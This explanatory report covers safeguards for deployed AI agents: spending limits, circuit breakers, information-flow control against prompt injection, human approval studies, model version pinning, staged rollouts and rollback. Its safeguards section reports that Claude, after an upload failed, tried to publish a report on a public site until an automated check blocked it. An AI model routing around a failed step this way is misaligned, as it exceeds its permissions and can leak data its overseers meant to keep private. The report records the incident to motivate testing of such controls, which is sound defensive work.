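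Refusing to retry can leave work unfinished. Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, compared three rules in 27 checks where a reply was missing. Always retrying completed nine workflows, with three violations of the goal. A strict rule completed none. A selective rule, which retried only where the tool's documented behaviour justified it, completed six without a violation. Li also found that even after a retry succeeds, the delayed first attempt can arrive and overwrite newer work.

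### Spending limits, rate limits and circuit breakers

Limits on spending and speed cap the harm that a repeated mistake can do before anyone notices. If an agent can make 20 payments an hour of up to €5,000 each, and staff take three hours to spot a problem, it can misspend up to €300,000. A daily cap of €50,000 would lower that maximum, but it would also hold up legitimate payments at the end of a busy month. The cap has to apply to all the agents together, or they can jointly exceed it, as EAIR's service agents did.

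A circuit breaker limits how often programs can call a failing service. It counts failed calls and, after a set number, blocks all calls for a while. It then lets one trial call through and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds. This stops retries from keeping an overloaded service overloaded. *RetryGuard* (2025) proposes a related method for cloud services, which suppresses retries when they are making the problem worse.

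A circuit breaker's threshold is hard to set. Suppose a healthy service fails 5% of calls at random. A breaker that opens after three failures in a row will open about 12 times in every 100,000 calls, each time cutting off a working service. A breaker that opens only after ten failures in a row will almost never cut off a healthy service, but it will open later in a real overload.

### Restricting where data can go

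The simplest way to limit what an agent can reveal is to withhold information that the task doesn't need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) cites AirGapAgent, which limits the private data supplied to a conversation. A calendar assistant that received only the user's busy times could not reveal that one of them was a medical appointment.

When the agent does need the data, a program can attach labels to it, as in Doshi and colleagues' calendar example, and check them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system designed mainly to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the agent in an email or web page. Normally, once the model has read untrusted text, every later decision counts as untrusted and risky actions need a person's approval. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable that the model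 can pass to a tool without reading, so these restrictions apply only if the model opens the variable.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extended FIDES with an agent called Prudentia, which knows the rules and plans around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a source once. If an email contains ten tasks, the user endorses the email instead of approving ten actions. They compared four agents on a set of office, travel and banking tasks, all running OpenAI's o3-mini:

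| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels data | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Earlier studies had found that such restrictions lowered task completion by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues reply that those studies compared restricted agents, which could never ask for help, with ordinary agents whose every action they assumed a person had approved. The objection is fair, but their own analysis assumes that a person asked to approve an attack would stop it. A single endorsement also covers more actions than a single approval, so a mistaken endorsement lets through every action it covers.

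If everything derived from a sensitive record is also labelled sensitive, an agent may soon be unable to do anything useful. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this problem, known as label creep, in teams of agents, without using a language model. Labels spread further when all messages went through a central coordinator than when agents contacted each other directly. Direct links reduced the loss of usefulness but gave the company more connections to monitor. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also helped, but no arrangement prevented the loss entirely, so somebody has to decide when a label can safely be removed.

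Labels would not have prevented the double payment, because the invoice came from the company's trusted database and the payment went to a legitimate supplier. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that these controls guard against attacks and leaks but not against a model's misunderstandings.

### Approval by people

Several of these designs have a person approve or reject what the agent proposes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but they may do so for many reasons besides danger.

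In an experiment, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

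Testers also became less attentive over time, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so engineers guarding a live database might do better. Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The users chose their own settings, and a model graded the harm.

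The dangerous commands in the experiment were recognisable from their text, but the manager who approved the €4,200 payment had no such clue. Approval is likely to work better when the screen shows a consequence, such as the €85,000 drop in the total owed, and when requests are rare enough for people to read them. Keeping requests that rare conflicts with the savings companies hope for. PostgresAI wants one engineer to oversee 1,000 clusters, and says its current service requires the owner's approval before a change reaches production. If the engineer had to approve one change per cluster each week, they would make 25 decisions an hour in a 40-hour week.

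### Safeguards that interact

Claude Code has a clear example of Perrow's warning that a safeguard can create a new way to fail. Users had written rules to let routine commands run without a prompt. When Anthropic added the automated check, the broadest of those rules would have let commands skip it, leaving some users with neither safeguard even though each feature was reasonable alone. Anthropic noticed the problem, and the automated mode now ignores those rules.

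If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This stops the agent from trying endless variations, but it may hand decisions to the user late in a long session, when the testers in Anthropic's experiment were least likely to notice danger. A run of blocked actions might make users more alert, but the experiment didn't test this.

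When a service rejects a request, a conventional program usually retries or stops, but an agent may look for another way to finish the task. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A company that adds a circuit breaker or a spending limit should therefore test what its agent does when either takes effect, including which other tools it tries.

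Removing an agent's connection to a system avoids much of the work of controlling what the agent does there. If an agent has no credential that can delete a database, nobody has to approve its deletions, set a threshold for them or work out how to reverse them.

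## Designs that contain changes to the system around the model

Permissions, approvals and undo limit the harm from an agent's actions. They protect much less against changes to the agent itself, its tools or the format of the records it reads. Suppose a company has 40 workflows that pay invoices, write to suppliers and draft refunds. They all call one model by name, start from the same instructions and use the same tool descriptions. An engineer who adds "keep replies short" to those instructions to tidy up the supplier emails may also change how the payment agent reports a doubtful invoice.

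Suppliers can also change a hosted model, or the servers it runs on, without changing its name. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. Sonnet 4's database function passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They suspect the supplier made an unannounced change, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result. The evidence for tools is firmer. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools changed their behaviour, but every server kept its version number.

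### Fixed model versions

Companies usually guard against these changes by requesting a specific, dated version of a model and keeping instructions and tool descriptions under version control, which records every revision and can restore an earlier one. They can then choose when to upgrade and test before they do.

Average scores are a poor guide to whether an upgrade is safe. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three OpenAI models the same 900 test items, 50 times each. They counted an item as better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

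| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items that got better | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

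The same procedure found no changes when the version labels were shuffled at random, so the changes it found with the real labels are very unlikely to be noise. However, the study used tests on which the models still made mistakes, and a company with easier tasks would probably see fewer changes.

The 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored superficial differences in format. A person reading the answers might not have noticed anything wrong, but a program that requires an exact format could have rejected them.

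The losses also depend on the company's prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged how well documents answered search queries. An upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 made 4.8% of cases worse with one prompt and 11.5% with another. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several signals for predicting which cases an update would make worse, including the new model's confidence, and none worked across all tasks and updates.

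A company therefore has to test upgrades on its own work. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each kind of risk, such as 100% valid output format and no security violations, and blocking any upgrade that misses one. They admit they set their own thresholds by intuition. A perfect score on a small test set also doesn't show that failures are rare, since 25 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 12%.

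### When the supplier withdraws the old version

A company can keep using a fixed version of a model only while the supplier runs it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the public code on GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models but 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice.

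Not all of these applications were broken in the meantime. Only 40% of the late changes repaired a live product, and some of the other applications may no longer have been in use. Moving off the Assistants API also required a rewrite, which may have pushed developers to plan ahead. The link between short notice and late migration is still plausible. Some failures were also hard to see. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden the error, as when one breed-identification program answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

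In 94% of cases the model's name was written directly into the source code, sometimes in several files. Developers could see each deadline more easily if they kept a single list of every model in use, with its retirement date. The replacement may still behave differently, so testing has to start well before that date. Few of the developers seem to have done much testing. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions Kim matched to retirements mentioned an evaluation or regression tests.

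### Data formats with checked meanings

Two versions of a tool can accept the same request and do different things with it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports an example in GitHub's tool server for agents. If a request to create a code repository doesn't specify who may see it, version 1.4 makes the repository private, but version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read the 1.4 description can reasonably leave the setting out. During a gradual upgrade or a rollback, that request may reach a 1.3 server, which would publish the code.

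Waiting for approval makes such a mismatch more likely. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool, Kim and Kang changed the tool's default while 12 requests were waiting for permission. All 12 then had the new effect. A manager can therefore approve one action and get another, even though nobody changed the request.

Stating the setting explicitly solved the problem in the GitHub case. The same principle would prevent the double payment if the accounting system gave every invoice a status, such as "unpaid", "paid individually" or "paid by combined transfer", and rejected any record without one. The program also has to check the meaning of each record as well as its format, since an empty date is a valid value. For instance, it could confirm that no transfer includes an invoice marked "unpaid". Agents can't be relied on to do this themselves. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment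 by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

The teams on both sides of an interface can turn these meanings into joint tests. The accounting team supplies real examples, including an invoice settled by combined transfer, and the agent's team records what the agent should do with each. Both teams run the tests before every release, much as Tang and colleagues wrote data through Spark and read it back through Hive. Without some arrangement like this, breaking changes may keep recurring. *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition* (Eldenk and Çetin, 2025) examined 107 incidents at the healthcare company Carbon Health. Changes that accidentally broke compatibility between the company's services and its apps contributed to 17 of them. These incidents held steady at three or four a year from 2021 to 2024, while database incidents fell from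 14 to none.

A company can also keep the definitions of outside tools fixed and require approval for any change. In a collection of tool updates that *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined, this rule would have required 2,004 new approvals, 807 of them for changes to a description or title only. Ignoring those 807 changes is risky because a model relies on the descriptions to decide when to use a tool. Comparing only the descriptions is worse. One security scanner that did this gave no warning when a tool's permitted inputs became broader.

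### What 123 failed upgrades had in common

The most detailed evidence on mismatched versions comes from ordinary software. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems, including the file store HDFS and the database Cassandra. They excluded bugs that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version. Of the 112 failures with enough information to tell, 63% were found only after release. About two thirds of the 123 affected all or most users.

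In 63% of the cases, the old and new versions made incompatible assumptions about stored data or messages. HDFS's developers, for example, added a storage type to the middle of a numbered list, which raised the number of every later type by one. An older version would have read those numbers as different types. In another third, the upgrade itself disrupted normal work. HDFS clients waited 30 seconds for a missing machine to return before marking it as permanently bad. That was long enough for a restart but usually not for an upgrade.

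Many of these failures should have been easy to find. None needed more than three machines to trigger, almost 90% needed no special timing, and half would have appeared if developers had run their existing stress tests during an upgrade with default settings. But the standard tests used only one version at a time.

The researchers built a tool that runs a system's existing tests across an upgrade. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. Of the 20 failures, 14 crashed the upgraded machine, and developers had confirmed seven by publication. A second tool, which compares the written definitions of data formats without running the software, found 878 incompatibilities in seven systems. Of these, 700 would certainly cause a failure, but only if the software exchanged the data concerned. Similar checkers were already freely available, but the developers had apparently not been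 using them.

The first tool reproduced only five of 15 known failures, so if it finds no problems, that is weak evidence that an upgrade is safe. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) generated new tests instead of reusing old ones and found 15 more data-format failures in current versions of three systems. Neither study gives a failure rate, and neither do the collections of agent incidents.

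### Releasing a change to 1% of tasks

A staged rollout applies a change to a small share of users or tasks first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company runs 1 million agent tasks a day and a new set of instructions causes 1 task in 1,000 to fail. A full release would cause 1,000 failures a day, while a release to 1% of tasks, or 10,000 a day, would cause about 10.

Whether anyone notices those 10 depends on what the monitor counts. If it counts errors and complaints, and 2% of tasks normally produce one, it would normally record about 200 a day from this group. Chance typically moves that total by about 14, so a rise to 210 would not stand out. Even if every failure produced a complaint, the company would need about 12 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Around 120 failures would occur in that time, as many as a full release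 would cause in three hours.

If the failures are double payments, which produce no error message, the monitor may detect none of them. A monitor that searches the ledger for invoices paid twice could find all 10 on the first day. The choice of what to count therefore matters more here than the size of the group.

In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of traffic. The overall error rate rises by just one percentage point, so engineers should plot each version separately. Google advises against comparing the whole system before and after a change, since other things may have changed in the meantime. It also advises against running several trial releases at once. The problems caused by the three changes to Claude Code overlapped, which made them hard to separate afterwards.

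Engineers also have to wait between stages. Amazon's guidance, quoted by the software company Graphite, is to wait at least an hour after updating the first machine and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. It also sets minimum amounts of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because engineers learn nothing from waiting if nobody uses the new code.

### Faults that pass the first stage

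Some faults take longer to appear than anyone could reasonably wait. Google's 2020 quota error had no effect for weeks, until a grace period ran out. Similarly, a trial that runs from the 3rd to the 15th of the month won't reveal that an agent mishandles month-end accounts.

Other faults depend on scale. If a new version makes five database queries per task instead of one, it adds 4% to the database's load when it handles 1% of tasks, but increases the load fivefold after a full release. A database with half its capacity free would handle the first stage easily but be overloaded by the full release.

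Rare settings are a third problem. Google had already released the Cloud code that failed in June 2025 to every region, but no policy had caused it to run. Han and colleagues describe a Cassandra bug that made a query for one row return two, but only when a row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block after someone had deleted the table's last column. Settings also tend to cluster by customer. If all 1,000 daily failures would happen at one customer, a trial with a random 1% of customers has a 99% chance of including no failures.

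A trial group can also cause failures in the group it is compared with. If the new version writes bad records into a shared database, agents on the old version will fail on them too, and the two error rates will look similar. Even so, staged rollout seems well worth doing. Waze estimated that staged rollout could prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, although that is an older figure from a page promoting a tool for such rollouts.

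### Switches and rollback

A feature switch turns off one part of a system and leaves the rest running. For example, a company could use one to turn off its agent's email tool while engineers investigate a leak, and let the agent keep reading calendars. Using a switch is quicker than reinstalling an old version and doesn't remove unrelated improvements. Engineers should delete switches they no longer need, because each one adds configurations to test.

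Rollback returns the whole system to an earlier version, but it can't repair damaged data. Brooker (2022) points out in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* that this applies to queued requests and unfinished work as well as to databases. Sometimes the old version can't start. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues' tool found, a new version of Cassandra crashed because it could not use a certain kind of old table. Before crashing, it had written logs that the old version could not read, so the old version crashed too.

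A useful rollback test runs the new version for a while, then starts the old version on the data the new one wrote. For an agent, the test should include requests still awaiting approval, since a rollback of GitHub's tool server could make a private repository public. Returning to an older model also needs testing, because the study of search judgements found that reversing a successful upgrade can make more cases worse than the upgrade did.

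### Independent cells

In a staged rollout, the old and new versions usually share a database and other services. Independent cells share less. Each cell is a complete copy of the system, with its own servers, data and settings, and serves a separate group of customers. If the company in the example had 20 equal cells, a change that corrupted one cell's database could disrupt up to 50,000 tasks a day instead of a million.

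Keeping data separate matters because one bad value can spread widely. Barletta, Cinque and colleagues (2024), in *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?*, ran about 9,000 experiments on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. In each experiment, they corrupted a stored value or dropped a message. About 3% of the experiments led to a failure across the whole cluster, and in more than 85% the user received no error message. If each cell has its own cluster, a failure like this stays within one cell.

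The benefit disappears if engineers change every cell at once. Brooker calculates that a machine that is down for a month each year is available about 92% of the time. With two such machines, either of which can carry the load, availability rises to 99.3% if they fail independently but stays at 92% if they always fail together. He considers software releases one of the main reasons that separate machines fail together. AWS therefore avoids changing more than one of a region's separate zones at the same time.

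Cells cost money, because each needs spare capacity and somebody has to maintain all the copies. They are also hard to keep fully separate when they contain AI agents. If all 20 cells call the same hosted model, a fault on the supplier's servers affects every cell, even if each is pinned to its own model version. An agent whose password works in every cell can also repeat one mistake in all of them. Separate credentials for each cell would prevent this. Using a different supplier for some cells would reduce the number affected by a supplier's fault, but the company would then have two models to test.

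### Urgent fixes

A slow rollout of a security fix leaves customers exposed, and attackers may learn of the flaw as soon as the company does. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up traffic to websites, faced this problem on 5 December 2025, when it was changing how its firewall read requests in response to a newly disclosed vulnerability in the web software React. It released that change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle it, so engineers switched the tool off through a different system, which updates all of Cloudflare's machines within seconds.

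According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (2025), switching off the tool triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for seven years in the code for disabling rules. Converge Digest reports that the outage affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles and lasted around 25 minutes. Cloudflare rolled out the urgent fix in stages, but a supporting change that looked harmless caused the outage.

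A company can shorten the stages for an urgent fix without skipping them. Cloudflare's errors began quickly, so running the change for a few minutes on a small share of its older machines would probably have exposed the bug. A short trial would miss faults that take days to appear, but that risk may be reasonable when attackers are already active. The switch that wasn't urgent could have waited for the normal process.

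After this outage and another in November 2025, Cloudflare began a programme to make configuration changes safer, which it completed in May 2026 (Cloudflare, *Code Orange*, 2026). The programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026, which began with a change meant to replace a risky manual task with an automated one (Cloudflare, 2026).
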